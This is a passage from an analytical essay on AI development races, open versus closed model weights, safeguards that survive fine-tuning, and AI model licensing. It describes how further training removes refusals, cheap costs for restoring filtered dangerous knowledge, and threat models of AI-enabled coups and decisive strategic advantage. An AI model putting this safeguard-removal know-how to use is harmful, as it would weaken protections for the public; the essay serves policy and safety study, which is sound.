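The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

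Suppose two teams have µ = 2 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, it now has a 1 per cent risk of disaster, which lowers its overall chance of winning safely by half a percentage point. Since the gain and the loss cancel out, neither team cuts safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

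Now suppose both teams know both capabilities and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the other team could win by taking almost no precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. It can choose complete safety and still be sure of winning only if it leads by at least 1. Over all possible pairs of capabilities, the average risk is 42 per cent.

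If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risks because it would otherwise probably lose. In this example a team's safety level is half its capability, and the average risk is 33 per cent. The formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks for this case and three others:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
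| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Open code and ideas make the teams more alike, which can be represented by lowering µ. With two bitter rivals, halving µ makes the race more dangerous however much they know, and so does adding three more teams. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing discoveries could build trust and so reduce enmity. If sharing halves both µ and *e* (last row), the risk is the same as in the first row when the teams know nothing or everything, but higher when each knows only its own capability. So in this model, open research reduces the danger only if it lowers enmity by a larger proportion than it narrows the differences between teams.

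Information about rivals can also raise or lower the risk. In the first row it raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts corners. In the last row it lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent, because teams with less enmity will be careful with a smaller lead, and the leader can now see that it has one. The safest position, in which nobody knows anything, seemed realistic to Armstrong and colleagues in 2013, when researchers did not know how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test one another's released models within days, so they can no longer be in that position.

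These results depend mainly on the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down and that the first team to finish decides the outcome for everyone. If customers refused to buy unsafe systems, precautions might help a team win. If the runner-up could keep a share of the benefits or repair the winner's mistakes, it would have less reason to skip precautions. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers disagree about this, and an overconfident team might take more risk than it intended.

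### Fast takeoffs and the plan to close later

The assumption that the first to finish decides everything fits a very fast, or "hard", takeoff much better than a gradual one. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever relied on a similar idea in a January 2016 email to Musk and others, which OpenAI published after Musk sued it in 2024. He argued that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI, which would then take off (quoted in Willison 2024).

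Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He still favoured sharing everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

In a gradual takeoff, the unscrupulous builder in Sutskever's argument would face many other AI systems of similar ability, and people would have some time to respond. This makes his argument weaker, although open research would still shorten the front-runner's lead at each stage.

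His plan also requires that a developer can start open and close later. Bostrom saw some merit in this, because anything a company publishes long before superintelligence would probably have spread by then anyway. But a company that remains free to close cannot convincingly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, which is one of the main reasons to want openness. He also thought early openness might create a culture or commitments that developers could not easily abandon.

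Reddel (2020) models this last possibility in *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University. He distinguishes eleven kinds of openness, each with five levels, and assumes that AI research usually moves in small steps from one combination to another, with a bias towards greater openness. He compares this to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball, for open, and one blue. Each ball drawn goes back into the urn. If it was blue, one ball of each colour is added; if it was red, only red balls are added, in numbers that grow with each round. Eventually almost every ball is red, and Reddel argues that AI research would likewise end up fully open and almost never move back.

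Reddel gives three reasons for the bias towards openness. Scientists and programmers have long valued sharing, many of them criticised OpenAI when it held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and nobody can retract information that others have already copied. He recommends full openness about safety methods and organisational goals, but as little openness as possible about science, code, data and development tools.

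The third reason holds for work that a developer has already published, but the developer can still withhold its next model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, yet in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety. Both motives counter the bias toward openness in Reddel's model. He acknowledged that the bias might be tiny or mistaken, and that his process is certain to reach full openness only given unlimited time.

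### Decisive power in a gradual takeoff

Power could become concentrated even in a gradual takeoff. A group has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to let it take over the world. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, treated whether a group could gain such an advantage as a separate question from how fast AI improves. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain one, even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

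Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, argued that weapons improved so quickly during and after the Industrial Revolution that a great power with a 30-year lead could have defeated the rest of the world. By that reasoning, a three-year lead might be enough if progress were 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months if it were 100 times faster.

The usual objection is that one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined to pull ahead. Kokotajlo replied that each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the leader only needs more secret innovations than any other single project. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the takeoff. He doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, since companies and governments would still consist of people. Even with spies inside the American atomic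 bomb project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its own bomb.

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that an important part of this argument was wrong. He still thought one project could gain decisive power in a gradual takeoff, but he saw a strong force against it if many projects shared in the acceleration. If a rival is three years behind and everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months to reach the leader's present position. The leader can keep a three-year lead only if it speeds up and the others do not.

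Secrecy makes that more likely. When a company publishes its best research tools, its followers speed up as well. But in late 2026, leading companies use unreleased models in their own research, so some of the acceleration benefits only them.

Kokotajlo has since argued against secret development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He objected that the same few people inside a company would judge whether a system as capable as humans was safe and control the power it gave them. A company could reduce both dangers by telling outsiders what its systems can do and how it plans to control them, without publishing the weights. *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap that Kokotajlo co-wrote and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, applies a similar idea to governments. In its scenario, the United States and China become highly transparent about AI research to prevent a race.

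Two governments could agree to slow down, and each could use transparency to check that the other was doing so. This is compatible with the finding that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous, because the teams in that model act separately. If the governments revealed their progress without agreeing on anything, that finding would still apply.

### Open weights as a check on concentrated power

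The case for open weights as a check on power is stronger now than when Musk made it. Anyone who tried to seize a country has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough of them could refuse to stop the attempt. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI could do much of this work, which would let a small group with exclusive access to the best systems seize power without their help. A company could also cut off a newspaper or a foreign government that rents its model, perhaps under pressure from the company's own government, just when the customer needed the model most. It could not do this to a customer already running an open-weight model on its own machines.

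Defenders of closed models reply that open weights would not equalise power. A company that publishes an old model can keep a better one for itself, and open models usually trail the best closed ones. Even if everyone had the same model, a group with a hundred times as many chips could run about a hundred times as many copies. Publishing the weights also helps people remove a model's safeguards. A law that gave courts, legislatures and independent auditors access to the best closed models might restrain a dominant company more effectively than an older model that anyone can download.

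But such a law is only as reliable as the institutions that enforce it. If a government itself tried to take power, it could cancel everyone else's access, but a newspaper could still use a weaker model on its own computers. Open weights therefore protect people against being cut off, though they do little to help anyone match the leader. For this protection, the published model can be somewhat behind the frontier, as long as it can do the work people would need to do without the leader's permission. Matching the leader would require frontier weights, the methods for training their successors and a comparable supply of chips. Publishing those weights and methods would also do the most to shorten the lead that a careful developer might need for safety.

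## What cannot be undone once model weights are published

A developer can publish a model's weights later if it keeps them private now, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing risk from open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

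### After the upload

A developer publishes a model's weights by putting them on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and people copy them to their own machines. If the developer discovers a serious fault a week later, it can delete its files and ask the site to block the model, but existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on directly. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites this as evidence that limits on who can have a model are hard to enforce.

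The developer also loses the power to repair every copy of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace a faulty version for every customer at once. After publishing the weights, it can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it. Some won't notice the update, and anyone who finds the fault useful will keep the old version.

Many users then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, perhaps to improve its Swahili or teach it a hospital's record system. This is one of the main benefits of publishing weights. But the same freedom lets people remove the model's refusals. Only one of them needs the skill to do it because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can publish an altered version for ordinary users to download. Very large models need expensive hardware, so the people best placed to misuse an open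 frontier model are those with plenty of money.

Finally, people can run the model in private. The developer does not see what they ask, so it cannot detect abuse or close an account. If they rent computers from a company that specialises in running AI models, that company at least knows which model they use and might help detect abuse, but if they use their own machine, nobody else need know. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that oversight then depends largely on users being open about what they do, which malicious users will not be. A licence cannot prevent the harmful uses it forbids. Developers can put hidden marks in a model to help trace copies, but a determined user can remove them.

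Companies that keep their weights private do not always use their control over the model well. Customers find ways around the safeguards, and fine-tuning, which some companies sell as a service, can weaken them too. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. But its developer can still respond after learning of a problem, as long as nobody has stolen the weights.

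### Safeguards that survive further training

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests only late in training, after it has learned the dangerous material. A little further training can undo those refusals, sometimes by accident. Researchers have tried to make these late safeguards harder to remove, and to keep the model from learning the material at all.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues took the first approach with TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate. Other researchers had also found that it resisted further training poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

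O'Brien and colleagues took the second approach. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full collection of text and removed documents related to biological threats for the others. Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter deleted all of these, about 8 to 9 per cent of the collection. In a milder version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

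They then tested the models on biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

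To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the team trained the filtered models further on the kind of text it had removed. The models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best late safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled the late safeguards.

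A safeguard ten times better than a weak one may still be weak. Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The public data and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to create, and dangerous material could be harder to assemble. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had the text and the expertise.

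Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but hardly affected their predictions for others. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The cost rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued, restoring the ability in a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000. That is a long extrapolation, but it does not suggest that size alone would stop a well-funded group.

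A newer method may further raise the cost of restoring filtered knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the data and also suppresses the unwanted knowledge throughout the main training, using medical text as a stand-in for that knowledge. In a model with 1 billion weights, restoring the missing knowledge took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat impaired what the model was supposed to learn, although the trade-off improved with model size. If a twentyfold increase carried over to the other experiments, a $100 attack would cost $2,000, but nobody has shown that it does.

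Filtering the training data does not protect against a user who gives the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding a late safeguard helped, but no combination withstood someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Filtering also seems to work better on precise facts than on general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse. It would probably be hard to apply to hacking, since a model needs much of the same knowledge to find a security flaw as to repair one. Methods developed later cannot protect a model that is already public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

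Filtering lets a developer that is unsure what to publish release a filtered model now and decide later whether anyone should have the full version. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently. A filtered model would protect nobody if the developer had already published the full version.

### What a release adds

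Even if a safeguard fails, the harm a model adds depends on what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues call this added harm marginal risk and propose six steps for assessing it. One of their examples, from early 2024, is using AI to find exploitable flaws in software.

| Step | Software flaws, as assessed in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to search for flaws |
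| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw |
| Existing defences | Defenders use similar tools, several layers of protection and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
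| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not greatly favour attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in the first case but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users had adapted open models to depict particular individuals, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and there were already victims. Because the risk varies so much by use, a single verdict on "open models" is of little use. Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left the analysis incomplete.

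The software verdict depended on its last row, and models have since become much better at programming. By August 2026, Z.AI was citing dual-use risks (that useful abilities can also serve harmful purposes) as a reason to let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. The 2024 verdict could still be right about the models of that year, most of which are weak by present standards. But a developer that relies on such a verdict needs it to remain true for as long as people can use the model, including with better tools and further training.

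The choice of comparison can also hide a risk. If a popular closed service can do everything an open model can, the open model's marginal risk looks close to zero. But if the company running the service later discovers and blocks serious abuse, the abusers can switch to the open model. Its marginal risk then rises even though the model has not changed.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or address unforeseen dangers. It also applies to one release at a time. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable.

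Suppose 10 per cent of untrained people can complete a dangerous task with the best open model, and developers agree to publish a new model only if it raises that figure by no more than 2 percentage points. After 15 releases, the figure could reach 40 per cent without any developer breaking the rule, because each one compares its model with a baseline that the previous release raised.

Developers could instead measure the total rise from a fixed date. With a limit of 10 points, they would have to stop after the fifth release. A fixed baseline could be too strict, however, because society may have improved its defences since then and could safely accept more capable models. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to compare the cumulative trend with society's ability to cope. Somebody would have to measure both, and if only one developer stopped at the limit, a rival might release a model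 instead.

### Between open and closed

Developers have options between full release and no release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose in *Beyond the Binary* that a model's openness should depend on how well its developer has shown that it is safe. Most models could remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could let only researchers with verified credentials download it, much as medical databases do. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would not release the model.

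A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI says it first had outside security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its servers, and published the weights only after further safety checks. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions. They would suspend the release of any model that crossed a red line, such as a specified level of help with biological weapons.

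| Option | Who has the weights | Can the developer still stop access? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service or sandbox | The developer | Yes, for everyone |
| Vetted download | Approved users | It can refuse new users, but must trust the existing ones to delete their copies |
| Delayed or staged release | The developer, until the final stage | Yes, until it publishes the weights |
| Full publication | Anyone | No |

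Vetted downloads are less reversible than they appear. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with 10 recipients and 63 per cent with 100. A sandbox avoids this risk but limits what researchers can do, and somebody has to pay to run it.

Delaying publication helps only if the developer uses the time to learn something and remains willing to cancel. A company that announces a publication date and lets customers plan around it has already made cancelling harder. Waiting also forgoes benefits that can't be recovered later, such as a hospital's use of the model this year. To justify waiting, the value of keeping the choice open has to exceed the value of those lost benefits.

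None of the reversible options protects users from being cut off, because a developer that can stop a dangerous user can stop any other user too. Publishing the weights of an older model can give users that protection. A developer could do this after a year or two of supervised use has revealed some of the model's dangers, and keep the model's successor on its own servers. Fewer dangers would then emerge after publication, but the developer still could not recall the older model.

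## What a software licence can and cannot make users do

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the licence is its only remaining control over how people use them. A licence can't physically stop anyone, so it changes what people do only if they choose to follow it or fear that a court will make them. For a court to enforce the licence, the developer needs a legal right, such as copyright or a contract, and the licence must make its permission conditional. Someone must then break the condition, and someone entitled to sue must notice and think a lawsuit worth the expense.

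Copyright usually gives the owner of conventional software the right needed to enforce a licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court considered a free program for running model railways. Its licence required anyone who copied its files to name their authors, and a company had copied some without doing so. The court held that breaking such a condition can infringe copyright even when the owner charges nothing. A copyright owner can ask a court to stop the copying. Someone with only a contract claim usually gets compensation for lost money instead, and a person who gives a program away has hardly lost any.

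### Whether anyone owns the weights

Whether copyright covers model weights is much less clear. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a file of weights is basically data and contains no copyrightable work. American copyright protects original expression by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory because effort and expense do not make a list of facts original. By the same reasoning, the expense of a training run would not by itself make the weights original, and an algorithm sets their values rather than a human author.

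The case for copyright in model weights is that engineers choose the data, architecture and training method, which shape the weights. Courts also protect computer programs in forms that no human could read. But engineers do not choose individual weights and could not predict them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable. No leading judgment has settled the question.

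Other rights do not obviously fill the gap. The European Union has a separate right for databases, but it protects investment in collecting existing material, whereas training creates new numbers. A company can protect private weights as a trade secret, but it loses that protection when it publishes them.

A licence can bind a user as a contract even when copyright does not protect the material. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another American appeals court enforced the licence on a disc of telephone listings against a buyer who had resold them, although it assumed that copyright did not cover the listings. The court added that the licence would not bind somebody who found the disc in the street. By that reasoning, a model's licence could bind a person who clicks "I agree" before downloading it, but not a person who gets the same file from a stranger. Some courts might not enforce the contract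 even against the person who clicked. In 2022 an appeals court in New York held that federal copyright law overrode a website's contract claim against Google over copied song lyrics.

These doubts hardly affect permissive licences. If nobody owns the weights, users are free to do what the licence would have allowed. But a licence that restricts users could turn out to be unenforceable. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom model licences also add legal risk because they are unclearly drafted. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licensing framework written for models instead of programs. It can reduce uncertainty for developers who want to give permission, but a standard licence cannot create rights that the law does not recognise.

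### Four kinds of licence

Developers use licences to influence quite different things, and some of those things are much easier to observe than others.

| Licence | What the developer tries to influence | When the main duty applies | Can the developer notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | How widely people adopt the model | When someone passes on a copy without the required notice | Often |
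| Copyleft | Whether improvements stay open | When someone distributes a modified version | Only if the version becomes known |
| Use restrictions | What people do with the model | At any forbidden use, even in private | Rarely |
| Commercial threshold | Who profits from the model | When a company is large enough | Usually, because companies advertise their services |

The main family of licences with use restrictions is RAIL, short for Responsible AI Licenses. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, came out under one in 2022. Its licence allows people to copy, alter and sell the model but forbids certain uses, including exploiting children, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. RAIL licences therefore pass their terms along as copyleft licences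 do, but they do not require anyone to publish their improvements.

Many licences combine these designs. Meta's Llama licences, for example, have both use restrictions and a commercial threshold.

### Thresholds that make large companies pay

Under the Llama 4 licence, a company must ask Meta for separate permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users. As IntuitionLabs explains, only the calendar month before Meta released the version counts. A start-up that passes 700 million users a year later never has to ask, at least for Llama 4. The clause therefore restricts only the few companies that were already very large.

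Newer thresholds affect far more companies. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added clause. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the clause, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". A year later Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much larger model, and sought a share of the money companies made from it as well as attribution.

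The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that a company selling "model as a service" must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in annual revenue. A company sells "model as a service" if its customers can run or fine-tune the model and control the inputs, settings or training data. A company that builds K3 into a particular feature of its own product does not need the agreement, though a very large one must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both requirements.

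The $20 million threshold applies to the company's total revenue, whatever share comes from Kimi. According to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models would be exempt, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue would need an agreement on its first day of offering K3. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, call the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. That is probably true of the American market, but SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025.

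Meta adopted a similar clause for Muse Spark Open, which it released on 15 October 2026, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Under the Muse Model License, a business that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $20 million in the previous twelve months must notify Meta and sign a commercial agreement before it sells access to the model. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* adds that developers may still use the model to train smaller ones. The new licence lets Meta charge nearly every sizeable company that wants to sell access to the model, whereas Llama's had kept that model from a few direct rivals.

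Meta had released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August under Apache 2.0. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, called this a true open-source licence without commercial restrictions, though she noted that Meta had published only the weights. Alibaba likewise publishes a small Qwen3.8 model under Apache 2.0 but puts a threshold in the licence for the largest one. The small models attract users, and the licences on the large ones determine who may compete to serve them.

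How much a developer can charge depends on the alternatives. Moonshot has discussed revenue shares of up to 30 per cent with companies including Microsoft, according to Huxiu. If a cloud company could sell $10 million of access to K3, or $8 million of access to an MIT-licensed model with the same running costs, K3 would be worth only $2 million more to it, so it would refuse a share above 20 per cent. DeepSeek and Z.AI still publish strong models under the MIT licence and earn money by selling access themselves. DeepSeek kept that licence for V4-Pro while raising its own peak-hour prices by 350 per cent.

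Large customers can quickly abandon conventional software when its licence becomes more restrictive. In March 2024, the company behind Redis, a widely used database, replaced the software's permissive licence with one that restricted cloud providers. Within days, the Linux Foundation had started Valkey, a free continuation of the last permissive version, with support from Amazon and Google. Redis offered an open-source licence again the following year. Cloud companies could similarly continue developing an old open-weight model themselves, but they would have to pay for further training to keep it competitive, so they are more likely to switch to another developer's model.

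A licence's terms also matter only while the model is worth using. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot promised to publish K3's successor on 4 November, a little over three months after K3. With each new model, the developer can write stricter terms and customers can leave.

### What happens to the terms downstream

Licences written specifically for AI models, which usually contain use restrictions, are common. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with use restrictions at the end of 2023. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face up to April 2025. Of the roughly 605,000 with licence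 information, 63 per cent had permissive licences, 19 per cent had AI-specific ones and only 0.6 per cent had copyleft ones. These figures are based on the number of models rather than how much they are used, so one popular base model with thousands of altered versions can greatly raise its licence's share.

Jewitt and colleagues then traced the licences into finished software. They took 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for Python files that mentioned them. They kept only projects whose code ran a model, which left 136,375 projects and 6,999 models. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the files of the projects that ran it.

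In 35.5 per cent of the links from a model to a project, restrictive terms had disappeared and the project had a permissive licence. AI-specific licences were kept in 0.4 per cent of cases and bans on commercial use in 6.7 per cent, whereas 92 per cent of permissive licences were followed by another permissive licence.

Jewitt and colleagues treat these losses as violations, which may be too strong. A Python project often contains only the model's name and an instruction to download it from Hugging Face. Its author may not be distributing the model, in which case putting an MIT licence on the code doesn't change the model's terms. The study did not examine whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose, but it does show that a programmer who finds such a project on GitHub will probably see no sign of the restrictions and so be unable to follow them deliberately.

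People keep the terms more often when they fine-tune a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 320,065 pairs of an original model and a fine-tuned version on Hugging Face and found that the licence differed in 15 per cent of them. Many of the originals had permissive licences that were easy to keep, so restrictions probably survive less often than this figure suggests. Licences that changed tended to become less restrictive. The licence for Google's Gemma lists forbidden uses and must accompany every copy, but models based on Gemma most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such list.

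### Who notices, and who sues

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its model terms, although people broke them regularly. Some companies had closed the accounts of customers who broke the terms, but that works only for hosted models.

A well-known dispute over an open-weight licence arose in March 2026, when the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model to more than a million daily users. Cursor did not mention that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) recounts that an outside developer discovered the connection within hours. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, Cursor had almost certainly passed the revenue level at which the licence required it to display Kimi's name. Moonshot then publicly described the arrangement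 as an authorised commercial partnership through a hosting company, and the matter seems to have ended without a lawsuit.

Publicity worked quickly here because Composer 2 was a famous product and the connection left traces that an outsider could find. Moonshot also had an obvious interest in getting credit. None of this would apply if a small firm privately used a model to screen job applicants in a way the licence forbade. The applicants would be harmed, but they would have no copyright in the model and no contract with its developer. The developer could perhaps sue, but it would have lost no money. A law against discrimination avoids this problem by giving the applicants or a regulator their own claim.

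Even large companies may struggle to tell what a licence covers. When Moonshot published the K2 clause, the licence researcher Moming Duan asked whether it would apply to someone who used Kimi only to clean training data for a different model. He also asked what counted as a derivative work and how to count monthly users when others could pass the model on. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) called the growing number of altered licences a "quagmire of legal noncompliance".

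### The dispute over use restrictions

The Free Software Foundation objected to RAIL licences in 2026 because they deny users the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Its founder, Richard Stallman, had given practical reasons for this position in *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them* (2012). He argued that a developer who forbade torture would have to ask a state's courts to enforce the ban, and a state that tortures people would ignore it. A computer system can also contain thousands of programs, and if each author banned something different, users would have to check every program's restrictions before using the whole system.

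The lists also reflect the values of the developers who write them. Willison quotes the licence of GLM-130B, an early Chinese model, which forbids any act that might undermine China's national security and national unity. A developer who thinks licences should enforce good values has to expect other developers to use them to enforce different values.

Kate Downing, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licensing, argues in *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"* (2023) that vague restrictions burden companies that try to comply and do little to stop people who intend harm. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, bans using the model for medical advice. A fraudster selling fake cures would ignore the ban, but a clinic with good lawyers might avoid the model even for a safe and useful purpose.

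In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) reply that developers need some way to discourage harmful uses that the law has not yet addressed. Developers can use a licence restriction to state what they consider unacceptable. The restriction may also give an employee grounds to object to a project, or lead a large company's lawyers to reject it. Defenders of these licences do not expect them to stop criminals, but much surveillance and automated decision-making is the work of established organisations that care about lawsuits and their reputations.

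A public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in February 2026 indirectly supports this reply. They disagreed about whether the department could use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons. *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) reports that the government wanted permission for every lawful use and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the talks failed. This suggests that the government expected the terms to have some effect. But Anthropic was negotiating a contract for a model that it could withhold, whereas the department could have downloaded an open-weight model and used it in secret.

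Large cloud companies also respond to licences. Moonshot has sought revenue-sharing deals with major American cloud companies, and the Chinese company Chinasoft International said in July that it had signed such a deal, according to Outlook Business. Companies that offer Kimi have to advertise it, so Moonshot can easily find them. They may also want Moonshot's technical help and early access to its next model, which would give them a reason to sign even if nobody owns the weights.

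Such agreements might restrain misuse better than a RAIL licence does. Few customers can afford to run a model with 2.8 trillion weights themselves, so most will rent it from a cloud company. The developer could require that company to watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts. Cloud companies already pass restrictions on to their customers. Databricks, for example, forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their output to build competing AI. But that restriction protects Moonshot's business, and the known details of Moonshot's agreements concern money, so it is unclear whether developers would use this power for safety. Their power would also weaken as computers became cheaper and more people could run the model themselves.

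### Copyleft in a gradual takeoff

In a gradual takeoff, copyleft licences might keep many groups close in ability by requiring them to share improvements. But this requirement has large gaps, even if copyright covers model weights.

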